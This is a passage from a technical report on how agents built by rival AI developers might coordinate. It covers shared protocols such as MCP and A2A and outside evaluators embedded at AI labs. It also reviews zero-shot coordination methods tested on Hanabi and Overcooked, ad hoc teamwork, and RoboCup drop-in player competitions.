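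The airline comparison suggests why rivals can cooperate more easily on safety than on compatibility. One airline's crash can frighten passengers away from all airlines, so every airline gains when a rival avoids a crash. But a leading AI developer may gain when a rival's agent fails to close a sale, and so have less reason to help make their agents compatible.

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is a permanent industry body for this cooperation. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Such a forum could also write a common security standard for joint runs or keep a list of failures between agents, but developers give up much less by sharing warnings than by sharing access to their models.

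### Shared protocols

Rivals have cooperated more on protocols. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect models to tools and data, and OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025. Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol connects agents to one another. Both companies have since handed their protocols to bodies under the Linux Foundation, a neutral non-profit, so no single competitor controls them.

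With A2A, an agent publishes a "card" that lists its skills, its address and how to log in. Another agent sends it a task, and the protocol defines labels for the task's progress, such as working, waiting for input, completed or failed. With MCP, each tool has a description of what it does and what inputs it needs, and the agent's software sends requests that match the description.

In the camera sale, A2A leaves the agents to decide what an opening price means, whether to believe a claim about the camera's condition, and when to walk away. Agents can settle some of this in plain language, but the protocol doesn't require them to.

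Protocols appeal to rivals because they offer some of the benefits of compatibility without revealing abilities. A2A is designed to let agents work together without exposing their memory, tools or internal logic. For joint training, the protocols would provide an existing message format and a model of neutral ownership. However, engineers can publish a message format and leave it unchanged for months, whereas a convention learned in joint training is spread through two sets of weights and may change with each new model.

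### An outside body

Rival AI developers have let the same outside organization examine systems they won't show each other. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Under the arrangement, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR then published its overall conclusions without needing their approval.

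METR limits which of its staff can see each company's confidential information. METR (2026) explains that it gives each unreleased model an animal codename, and only researchers working on that model's evaluation can see its outputs. New staff practise answering awkward questions, since even confirming that METR lacks access to a model can reveal something confidential.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices using company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in preset categories and decides what falls within those categories.

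OpenAI's programme, announced in November, is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out six weeks of access to a handful of models, at least one internal. OpenAI approves the staff and pays for computing but not for the work. Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings.

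*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes OpenAI's programme of embedding outside assessors but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman pledged in September. Transluce, one of the assessors, also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complains that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

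A joint run could borrow much from these arrangements, including vetted staff, company-controlled equipment and a route for appeals. The assessors also handle the kind of material a joint run would involve. For example, OpenAI plans to let METR examine rollouts and saved versions of a model from its largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire's work comes closest to training, because OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to improve their models.

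METR's internal information barriers would be harder to copy. METR can keep one company's evaluation separate from another's, but the operator of a joint run has to put two companies' agents in the same rollout. At least some of the operator's staff would need to read both sides of the conversation to find out why training had failed.

Redaction would not solve the problem either, because a company can't redact a skill that a rival's agent has already learned. With a written report, it can remove sensitive material before rivals read it. Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to keep out information that "could accelerate other AI developers", removing most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It also refused to give a UK parliamentary committee the unredacted report. In a letter to the committee, White (2026),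 Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter. A joint training run would need supervision at least that steady, from an operator willing to overrule either company about rewards or suspected copying. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with developers affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. An operator that depended on two rivals for its work would face similar pressure from both.

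METR also let any company leave its pilot silently before approving the release of its information. That made joining safer, and a departure would have done little harm to the other companies. In a joint training run, one company could leave in the third month with most of what it wanted, while the other would be left with an agent only half adapted to a partner that had stopped training. A deposit forfeited by leaving early could discourage this, but it would give a leading company that already doubted the run another reason not to join.

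## Why separately trained agents fail to coordinate

If rival developers don't train their agents together, the agents first interact when customers use them. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of getting separately trained agents to cooperate the first time they are paired. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the problem with the example of self-driving cars from several companies that meet in new traffic situations every day.

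In this problem, the designers can't settle in advance what their agents will do, but they can agree on a learning rule, a general procedure for turning a task into a trained agent. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that the rule must not depend on any particular game. "Treat identical options alike" would qualify because it applies to any game, unlike "keep left". Two companies that refuse to share their models could still agree on such a rule.

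### Self-play and cross-play scores

Many tasks have two roles, such as writing a function and writing the code that calls it, so a training run produces a policy for each. Call the policies from run A A₁ and A₂, and let J be the average score of a pair, as before. The self-play score is

SP(A) = J(A₁, A₂)

The cross-play score pairs policies from two different runs and averages the two ways of assigning the roles:

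XP(A, B) = ½ × [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)]

If both runs score 20 in self-play but the mixed pairs score 6 and 10, the cross-play score is 8.

Researchers seldom have agents from rival companies to test, so they usually run one training program several times with different random seeds, which are numbers that determine the starting weights and other chance events in training. Pairing agents from different runs is called inter-seed cross-play. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, call a high inter-seed score necessary but not sufficient for coordinating with unfamiliar agents. It is necessary because agents that fail with another run of their own method are unlikely to succeed with an unfamiliar agent.

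### The lever game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers. They earn 1 point if they both pull the same lever among the first nine, 0.9 if they both pull the tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers.

Self-play settles by chance on one of the nine levers worth 1 point and earns that point every time. A second run does equally well by itself, but it matches the first run's lever only one time in nine, so the average score when agents from separate runs are paired (cross-play) is 1/9, or about 0.11. Nothing in the game distinguishes the nine levers from one another, so a player who treats them alike can only guess among them. Both players can single out the tenth lever, however, and earn 0.9 points. Self-play never chooses that lever because it is the worst one for players who train together. For strangers,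 it would be the better choice even if it were worth only 0.2 points, since that is still more than the 1/9 they would average by guessing.

### Unfamiliar situations

Agents can also fail to coordinate even when their conventions don't conflict. Researchers often test cooperation with Overcooked, a simplified video game in which two cooks move around a kitchen and share a reward for each soup they deliver. In the Counter Circuit layout, agents scored 163 in self-play but only 59 in cross-play.

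Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, traced most such failures to agents meeting situations they had never practised, for instance when a new partner took a different route or left a plate on another counter. They let agents from different runs play each other and saved every tenth state of the kitchen. Each agent then trained with its usual partner, starting from these saved states. Although agents from different runs never trained together and so couldn't develop a shared convention, the cross-play score in Counter Circuit rose to 140. In another layout it rose from 138 to 193, close to the self-play score of 200.

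Two companies could try something similar by letting their agents meet in a test and recording the situations that arise. Each company would then train its own agent separately, starting from those situations. With language models, the recordings would include some of each agent's text, but far less than a joint training run would reveal.

### Other-play

When conventions do conflict, the agents need a way to avoid arbitrary choices. Other-play, the method Hu and colleagues proposed, trains an agent with a copy of itself that has had its options relabelled at random. The relabellings, φ, are the game's symmetries, meaning changes of name that leave its rules and rewards the same. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

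J(OP) = average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

In the lever game, where two agents score only if they pull the same lever, φ randomly shuffles the nine equal levers. An agent that always pulls lever 3 matches its partner only one time in nine, so it learns to pull the tenth lever, which φ leaves in place.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players build a stack in each of five colours, from 1 up to 5, for a perfect score of 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own. They have a limited supply of hints, each identifying every card of one colour or number in the partner's hand. The team has three lives and loses one each time a player plays a wrong card. The five colours are interchangeable, so they can be relabelled in 120 ways, as *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) notes.

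Agents trained by ordinary self-play averaged 23.97 when playing with themselves but 2.52 in cross-play, where they were paired with separately trained agents. Other-play raised the cross-play score to 15.32. Agents that were also trained to predict whether each of their cards was playable did best, scoring 22.07, though agents trained on this prediction task without other-play scored 17.65. Self-play scores stayed around 24 under all of these training methods.

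Twenty people from a board game club also played with both kinds of agent. With the other-play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With a self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games.

Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries, which designers may not fully know. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn approximate symmetries, but the method isn't guaranteed to find them all. Other-play's relabelling also fails to remove some conventions. In one Hanabi run, the agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't affect this convention because the hint means the same thing whatever its colour.

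Even with a complete list of a game's symmetries, other-play can leave more than one optimal plan. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) analyses a game in which two players each choose one of two identical levers, see each other's choice, and then choose again. If they happen to match in the first round, they can both repeat their choice or both switch. Either plan is optimal under other-play, but the players fail if one repeats and the other switches. Two companies could therefore both apply other-play correctly and still produce incompatible agents.

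### Off-belief learning

In Hanabi, a hint that a card is green tells a player the card's color, whatever conventions the players use. If the players have also agreed to point out only cards that are ready to play, the hint also means "play it". *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that starts from the literal information and adds further interpretation in controlled steps.

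At each step, the agent assumes that a fixed policy, π₀, chose all past actions and that the policy it is now learning, π₁, will choose all future ones. It values an action a after history h as

Q(a | h) = Σₛ P₀(s | h) × [reward now + expected later reward under π₁]

where P₀(s | h) is the probability of the hidden situation s if π₀ had produced that history. When π₀ acts completely at random, a partner's choice of action says nothing about what the partner knows. Only the facts it reveals count.

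In a small game that shows the effect, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which. Alice can turn a light on or off without losing points, give up 3 points to show Bob the animal, or end the game and earn 1 point. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points, a wrong guess loses them 10, and declining to guess earns them 1.

In a game where Alice sees an animal and Bob can guess what it is, self-play finds a code for signaling with a light, such as "on means cat", and the pair earns 10 points. Another training run may find the opposite code, and a pair with one agent from each run then loses 10. With off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as if Alice had set it at random. Guessing from the light is then worth 0 on average, so he declines to guess and earns 1. If Alice instead shows him the animal, which deducts 3 points, he guesses correctly and the pair earns 7. Alice therefore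 shows him the animal in every run that uses this method.

Hu and colleagues proved that each π₀ leads to a single π₁ once the randomness setting is fixed. In Hanabi, the first level of off-belief learning scored 20.92 without relying on conventions. The second level uses the first level's policy as its π₀, so it can infer, for example, that a partner who avoided a move that seemed useful knew a reason not to make it. The fourth level scored 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 when agents from separate training runs were paired.

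Agents at higher levels do this partly by reading more into each action. *The Convention Gap* (2026) compares how players use hints with what the hints literally say. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) reports that this gap grew from 1.57 percentage points at level 1 to 21.68 at level 5. Agents from separate runs interpret actions the same way because they all built their interpretations from the same starting point, but a stranger who started somewhere else may interpret those actions differently.

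The method also needs a simulator that can replay a game from imagined hidden situations, and it takes a long time to train. Training six levels for two-player Hanabi took more than 240 hours per run on one processor, compared with more than 40 hours for ordinary training of a similar agent.

### Entropy regularisation

The cheapest method changes one setting in ordinary self-play. Entropy measures how random a policy is:

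H(π) = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a)

Entropy, H, measures how random an agent's choice of action is. With two actions, H is about 0.69 when both are equally likely and 0 when the agent always picks the same one. Many training algorithms add a small bonus, α × H, to keep agents exploring. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) made α much larger than usual.

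In the cat-and-dog game, Bob might by chance lean slightly towards reading "on" as "cat". Alice then does better by using "on" for "cat" more often, which strengthens Bob's habit until they share a code. A large entropy bonus prevents this by pushing both back towards random choices. Forkel and colleagues proved that, above some value of α, an idealised form of training always ends at the same policy, which treats symmetrical options alike. That policy may be quite random, so after training they make the agent always take its most likely action.

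In two-player Hanabi, raising α from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, while the self-play score fell only from 24.51 to 24.48. With three players, the cross-play score rose from 3.57 to 24.28. Raising α beat the earlier methods designed specifically for zero-shot coordination.

The method fails when a good plan requires a reliable partner. If Alice loses 8 points instead of 3 for showing Bob the animal, the best plan that avoids codes still earns 2. But a large bonus makes Bob guess wrong too often for Alice to risk 8 points, so she ends the game for 1. The method also fails in the lever game. If the partner pulls all ten levers about equally often, each of the nine 1-point levers is worth about 0.1 and the odd lever about 0.09, so the agent prefers the nine levers it can't choose between.

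### Training with varied partners

A developer can also prepare its agent for partners with different policies, rather than try to make every run arrive at the same policy, as the methods so far do. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced one way to do this, called fictitious co-play. The developer first trains a pool of partners by self-play with different seeds, saving each partner at the start, middle and end of training so that the pool includes beginners as well as experts. It then freezes the pool and trains a new agent to work with all of them.

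Strouse and colleagues trained an agent to play Overcooked with 32 partners and earlier versions of those partners. When paired with a model that imitated human players, the agent helped deliver 10.6 soups per game. An agent trained without the earlier versions helped deliver only 4.7. This supports filling a training pool with a company's own older models, which cost nothing extra to make.

The agent can still fail if its training pool has no partner with the same preferences as the person it later works with. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with onions and tomatoes. Onion soup takes fewer moves, so every partner in a self-play pool learns to make it. When a person who prefers tomatoes starts a tomato soup, the trained agent spoils it. Training more partners from new random seeds would not help, because they would also choose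 onions.

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, instead train agents with a single partner across many environments. They aim to teach general habits of cooperation that carry over to new partners and new problems.

### Scores on harder games

Hanabi no longer separates the best methods, since several approach a perfect score between runs. Two newer games do.

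Gessler and colleagues built Overcooked V2 after finding that the original game mostly tested how agents handle unfamiliar situations. The new version limits each cook's view and often shows the recipe to only one of them. In some layouts, the informed cook can give up some reward to press a button that displays the recipe. In others, the informed cook has to demonstrate the recipe by choosing ingredients, or the cooks learn only whether a delivered soup was right. Agents trained by playing with copies of themselves invent codes, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter, and then deliver wrong soups or stand still when a new partner doesn't understand them.

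*The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) adapts Yokai, a card game in which players group face-down cards by colour. On each turn, a player looks at two cards privately, moves one, and then reveals or places a hint card. Hints can show several colours and needn't be true. Players score more by ending the game early, but only if the cards are already grouped correctly, so each player has to judge what the other's moves meant.

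The table lists self-play scores first, then inter-seed cross-play scores. The Overcooked V2 figures come from the simpler layout of each type. The Yokai version uses two players and nine cards, and reminds agents of every card they have seen.

| Method | Overcooked V2, costly button | Overcooked V2, delivery feedback | Overcooked V2, demonstration | Yokai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 | 172 / 36 | 7.5 / 1.6 |
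| Added starting states | 156 / −17 | 161 / −55 | 170 / 112 | Not tested |
| Other-play | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 | 149 / 47 | 6.6 / 4.8 |
| Fictitious co-play | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 | 22 / 1 | Not tested |
| High entropy | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 7.5 / 4.1 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 4.5 / 2.8 |

On the demonstration layout, self-play agents lose almost four-fifths of their score when they change partners. Training from additional starting states recovers more than half of that loss, so unfamiliar situations again caused part of it. This training helps much less where the cooks need a signal. Fictitious co-play does best on the button layout but poorly elsewhere, perhaps because Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small pool of training partners.

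Yokai players who never end early and place every hint correctly earn 4, so even other-play's score of 4.8 when agents from different runs were paired is only a little better than cautious play. Five people averaged 5.7 over 25 games without the memory aid. Other-play did best in Yokai, followed by high entropy, but in Hanabi high entropy did best and other-play came last of the three specialised methods. In three-player Yokai, high-entropy agents learned to end the game immediately and averaged 0.9.

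Other-play agents' scores also depended on which symmetries their designers chose. Agents from different runs scored 2.1 together when the designers relabelled only the colours and 4.8 when they rotated the layout. A designer who reused only the colour symmetry from Hanabi would have got the lower score.

These methods train small networks from scratch, and coding agents have since outperformed them on both games when agents from separate runs are paired. The failures still show how much coordination depends on how each agent was trained.

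### Agreeing with a stranger

Chirra and colleagues tested trained agents with two kinds of Hanabi partner from outside these training methods. The first kind imitates people, and Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues built these bots from a large collection of human games for *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025). The second is the Will-Hanabi bot, a hobbyist program that follows written conventions developed by human players.

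| Method | Self-play | Between runs | With human-trained bots | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| High entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief learning, level 6 | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |

The human-trained bots score 23.80 among themselves, and the Will-Hanabi bot scores 21.05 with a copy of itself. Off-belief learning at level 4 scores less than half a point lower when paired with another run of the same method, but almost 19 points lower when paired with the Will-Hanabi bot. Chirra and colleagues give no points for a game if the team loses all its lives, so a pair that scored 20 in a quarter of its games and lost all its lives in the rest would average about 5.

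High entropy almost eliminated the gap between runs but didn't clearly improve results with either kind of outside bot. Agents from different runs coordinate because they reach the same policy, which need not resemble the policies of other agents. Similarly, the level 6 agents did slightly better than the level 4 agents when paired across runs but much worse with the human-trained bots, though a different training algorithm may explain part of that.

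A company that tests its agent only with agents from other runs of its own training program could badly overestimate how well its agent will coordinate with a rival's. A near-perfect score would show that the program gives consistent results, but the rival's agent may have learned from different data, rewards and partners.

### What companies could agree on

A common training rule would avoid most of the obstacles to joint training. Each company could train alone, on its own schedule, without revealing its weights or its agent's messages. The companies could also publish the rule so that smaller developers could use it.

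Companies also have a fairly good incentive to use other-play. Hu and colleagues proved that if one designer uses it, the other can do no better than use it too, provided that the options carry no labels. However, a company's own agents earn less with each other, getting 0.9 in the lever game instead of 1. If a rival uses other-play and the company uses self-play, the company's agents earn 1 with copies of themselves and nothing with the rival's. The company gains from self-play only if more than 90% of its agents' encounters are with copies. An agent that could tell which company its partner came from could avoid the loss by keeping a private convention for copies and using other-play with everyone else.

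The details of the rule would be harder to settle. Forkel and colleagues found that Hanabi agents trained with different values of α were almost perfectly compatible only when both values were high and close together. Networks without memory needed much higher values than networks with memory. Rival language models differ in far more ways than these small networks, so two companies could use the same setting and get different results. Off-belief learning would require the companies to share a starting policy, and other-play would require them to share a list of symmetries, which nobody has for a task like writing software.

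The principle behind off-belief learning may be more useful than the method itself. In the shared codebase, the equivalent of giving up some reward to show Bob the animal is to state exactly what a function returns, or to check before relying on it. If both companies rewarded this habit in training, their agents might use a few extra tokens but avoid the mismatch between a list and a dictionary. This wouldn't resolve a negotiation over price, because all these methods assume that the agents share one score.

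Language models can also coordinate using the names of real options, which the lever game rules out. Two models might both choose a lever labelled "main" without any special training. But names can also mislead, since each model may consider a different choice natural. Hayler and colleagues propose giving every agent the same short text of general coordination principles, as a counterpart to a common training rule. Companies could agree on such a text more easily than on an entropy setting, and each could use its own method to train its model to follow it. A rival could then test whether an agent follows the text without seeing how its developer trained it.

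## Ad hoc teamwork with unknown partners

Researchers call cooperation with unfamiliar partners ad hoc teamwork. A company can prepare its agent for this without agreeing on anything with the partners' developers, even a training rule. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) compares the problem to a bicycle accident in a foreign park. Several passers-by rush to help, but they have never met, may not share a language, and don't know who has a phone or first-aid training. Each has to judge what the others can do and find a useful job.

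### One designer, one agent

Stone and colleagues challenged researchers to build a single agent that could work well with previously unknown teammates. The designer can't improve those teammates, which may be old programs that nobody can change or agents that belong to someone else.

They also proposed a way to compare two candidate agents. The tester draws a working team from a pool of possible teammates and replaces one random member with the first candidate, then fills the same place with the second. After many draws, the candidate with the higher total score is the better teammate, though only for that pool.

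*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem by three assumptions, which are that the agents have not coordinated beforehand, the designer has no control over the teammates, and all the agents share a common goal. Zero-shot coordination relaxes the first assumption when it lets designers agree on a training rule. Competing companies are closer to ad hoc teamwork, because they choose their training methods separately and keep most of the details secret. The assumption of a common goal fits two coding agents better than it fits a buyer and a seller. Unlike strangers who meet by chance, companies can study a rival's released agent in advance if its terms of service allow it.

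### Guessing the partner's type

The standard method has three steps:

1. Before release, the designer builds a library of types. Each type is a policy that a partner might follow, so it gives a probability for every action the partner could take.
2. In use, the agent observes the partner's actions and updates its belief in each type.
3. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected score under those beliefs, then observes the partner again.

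The second step uses Bayes' rule. If the partner has taken actions a₁ to aₙ, the belief in type θ is proportional to

P(θ) × P(a₁ | θ) × … × P(aₙ | θ)

where P(θ) is the belief before the first action. The agent then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a coding agent shares a codebase with an unknown partner that either posts a message or edits a file on each turn. The agent's library contains two partner types. An "announcer" usually posts a message before changing a data format, while a "silent editor" usually makes the change without announcing it. The agent can rely on the partner's messages or spend time checking the partner's files. It sees the partner edit a file on two turns in a row.

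| | Announcer | Silent editor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an edit on each turn | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Belief at the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Belief after one edit | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Belief after two edits | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Score if the agent relies on messages | 10 | 2 |
| Score if the agent checks files | 7 | 4 |

At the start, relying on messages is worth 6 on average and checking files is worth 5.5, so the agent relies on messages. After the first edit, the products are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, which become 0.22 and 0.78 when scaled to sum to 1. After two edits, relying on messages is worth about 2.6 and checking files about 4.2, so the agent checks files.

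The best response may also be to teach the partner. Stone and colleagues describe a game in which two players take turns pulling one of three levers. One player knows the average reward from each lever. The other doesn't know the averages, can't pull the best lever, and always chooses whichever of the other two has given the best rewards so far. The informed player sometimes does better by skipping the best lever for a turn to show its partner the reward from another one.

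### A partner outside the library

Now suppose the stranger is neither an announcer nor a silent editor. It edits on nine turns out of ten, and it changes a file's format whenever another agent has just read that file. Checking files earns nothing with this partner. Waiting for it to finish would earn 5, but the agent never waits, because waiting earns only 3 with either type in the library.

After nine edits and one message, the agent calculates odds of about 30,000 to 1 that its partner is a silent editor. Both types it considers are wrong, but Bayes' rule only compares them with each other, so more evidence makes the agent more confident in the one that fits better.

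The agent could also check how well the type it considers most likely explains the partner's record, but this may take too long to reveal a poor fit. A silent editor would make at least nine edits in ten turns about 15% of the time, so that record gives little reason to doubt the type. At least 90 edits in 100 turns would be strong evidence against it, since a silent editor would make that many less than twice in a million runs, but the task may be over by then.

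Good predictions don't guarantee a good response either. Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, in *Making Friends on the Fly*, measure an agent's knowledge of its partner as

K = 1 − D(true, predicted) / D(true, uniform)

where D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and "uniform" means treating every action as equally likely. K is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for uniform guesses. A separate formula makes it negative for predictions worse than uniform guessing. In the example, the agent predicts an edit 70% of the time when the true figure is 90%, so K is a respectable 0.68. The agent predicts most of the partner's actions but has no model of the one habit that ruins their work.

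### Learned libraries

Designers originally wrote the types by hand, but an agent can also learn them from past partners. Barrett and colleagues developed PLASTIC, which has two versions. PLASTIC–Model learns a model of each past partner's behaviour and uses these models to plan. PLASTIC–Policy learns a policy for playing with each past team, then chooses among these policies when it meets a new team. Mirsky and colleagues explain that, to choose, it finds the most similar moment in its records of each past team and compares what happened next with what the new team just did.

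PLASTIC-Policy works better with large or continuous sets of actions, where planning ahead is slow. Planning with a separate model of each teammate is more flexible when familiar kinds of teammates appear in new combinations.

Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC with more than 40 unfamiliar teams in a pursuit game and seven in simulated football. Independent developers had created the teammates, and the researchers did nothing to make them resemble the partners PLASTIC had learned from. PLASTIC still adapted quickly by using similarities between the old and new partners. This is encouraging for companies whose agents meet rivals' agents, but PLASTIC only had to learn about its partners, not about how its actions would affect the game. A coding agent often has to learn about an unfamiliar codebase as well as its partners.

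Later methods replace the list of types with a neural network that turns a partner's recent actions into numbers describing its behaviour. Partners with similar habits get similar numbers, so the agent can respond to a mixture of familiar habits. The agent can still misread a habit unlike any in its training. Another method, AATEAM, trains a network for each past team to recognise that team from a sequence of moves instead of a single move.

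A developer with too few real partners can generate artificial ones. Mirsky and colleagues list two ways to do this: using genetic algorithms, which breed and select varied policies, and changing the training reward so that partners behave differently from one another. A method called GPL handles teams whose members come and go during a task, which would suit a shared codebase where a customer may add or remove agents at any time.

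*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) considers a warehouse where proprietary software could prevent an operator from controlling more than one of the robots. The paper's algorithm uses recorded encounters to match each of the other robots to the type it most resembles. It then picks the best available policy that meets limits on harm, such as collisions, with a chosen level of confidence. If no policy qualifies, it returns none. In the paper's tests, the algorithm consistently found reliable policies and needed less data than standard methods.

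The guarantee depends on the other robots behaving as they did in the recordings, whatever the operator's own robot does. A rival's software update or a partner that adapts would break that condition. The tests also give the algorithm a list of possible partner policies, so they measure how well it recognises a listed partner more than how well it copes with a new one. New partners can be much harder to work with, as the Hanabi agents' poor results with the Will-Hanabi bot showed.

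### Robot football with strangers

Stone and colleagues suggested in 2010 that RoboCup, an annual robotics competition, could hold pick-up football games between robots from different teams, and the organisers did so three years later. *Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition* (Genter, Laue and Stone, 2016) describes the first three of these competitions, held in a league where every team uses the same small humanoid robot, the NAO, and competes only on software. Over those years, 30 organisations made 56 entries.

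Each side had five robots, ideally all from different teams. The organisers announced the line-ups between 30 minutes and a few hours before each game and told the teams not to coordinate. In ordinary games, each team names its goalkeeper in advance. Here, the first robot to enter its own penalty area got the goalkeeper's privileges, so a side could end up with no goalkeeper or with several robots trying to keep goal.

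The robots could send each other messages in a standard format, giving details such as their position, where they saw the ball and, from 2014, the role they intended to play. Using the format was optional in 2013 and compulsory in 2014, but some teams ignored the rule until the organisers began checking messages automatically in 2015. Robots that left out required information then had to stay off the field, but the check couldn't ensure that the information was true.

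### Scoring a teammate

Goals alone are a poor measure of a robot's teamwork because all five robots on a side get the same result, so the organisers added human judges. In 2015, judges gave a robot 1 to 4 points for each helpful act, such as a pass, and deducted 1 to 4 for acts like pushing a teammate or taking its ball. They also marked each robot from 0 to 10 for positioning and for participation. The final score gave up to 200 points for the judges' marks and up to 100 for wins and draws.

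| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 6 | 23 | 27 |
| Games | 4 | 15 | 19 |
| Winner | B-Human | B-Human | HTWK |
| Correlation with main competition ranking | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Top five drop-in robots against the main champion | Not played | Lost 4–2 | Lost 5–0 |

The correlations suggest that a good football team doesn't necessarily produce a good drop-in player, although the 2013 figure covers only six teams. The University of New South Wales won the main competition in 2014 and 2015, but its robot came ninth as a drop-in both times. The judges rated the robot highly in both years, while the sides it joined did poorly, so its rank may partly reflect weak teammates.

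The scoring also affected how the robots played. In 2014, some teams kept their robots out of goal because they thought goalkeepers would earn fewer points from the judges. The organisers changed the rules, and more robots played in goal in 2015. A shared test for companies' agents could create the same problem if it rewarded the agent that closed a sale but not the one that supplied accurate information.

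### What good partners did

Many robots sent false information, often because they had lost track of where they were on the field. The German team B-Human's robot compared its teammates' reports of the ball's position with its own sightings, and relied on a teammate once several of that teammate's reports had matched. In 2015, the top four robots all used their teammates' messages and could switch between roles, and at least two of them filtered out unreliable messages. The fifth-placed robot, from the Taiwanese team NTU RoboPAL, ignored every message and just chased the ball.

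Experience with unfamiliar teammates may also have helped. Four of the top five teams in 2014 had played in a practice drop-in competition in Germany a few months earlier. The same four finished in the top five again in 2015, after another practice competition. But they may just have been better teams or worked harder on their drop-in players.

The five best drop-in robots of 2015 nevertheless played badly together. Several went for the ball at once, and none consistently attacked or defended away from it. Genter and colleagues suggest that programmers had made the robots wary of weak teammates, and that the robots couldn't adjust to capable ones. As other companies' agents improve, a company that trains its agent to distrust all unfamiliar agents could run into the same problem.

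Simulated robots provide better evidence, because researchers can replay their games thousands of times. MacAlpine, Genter and colleagues did this for two simulation leagues in *The RoboCup 2013 Drop-In Player Challenges* (2014). In the 2D league, one team came last of nine in the seven official games but third over 4,200 replays. WrightEagle, the top-ranked team in the main competition, came last in the replays, and the sides it played on lost by an average of 6.2 goals. The 19 games that real robots played in 2015 are therefore too few to support fine distinctions between teams.

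In the 3D league, the average goal difference of the researchers' own agent rose from 0.78 to 1.37 when it only dribbled and never kicked the ball. This was probably because it was more skilful than most of its teammates, and kicking risked giving them the ball. An agent that joins weaker strangers may therefore help most by doing more of the work itself, even though passing makes sense among copies of a strong player.

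MacAlpine and Stone (2017), in *Evaluating Ad Hoc Teamwork Performance in Drop-In Player Challenges*, tried to separate teamwork from skill. They first had full teams of copies play each other, then used the results to predict how each agent should do on mixed sides:

teamwork = actual goal difference on mixed sides − goal difference predicted from skill

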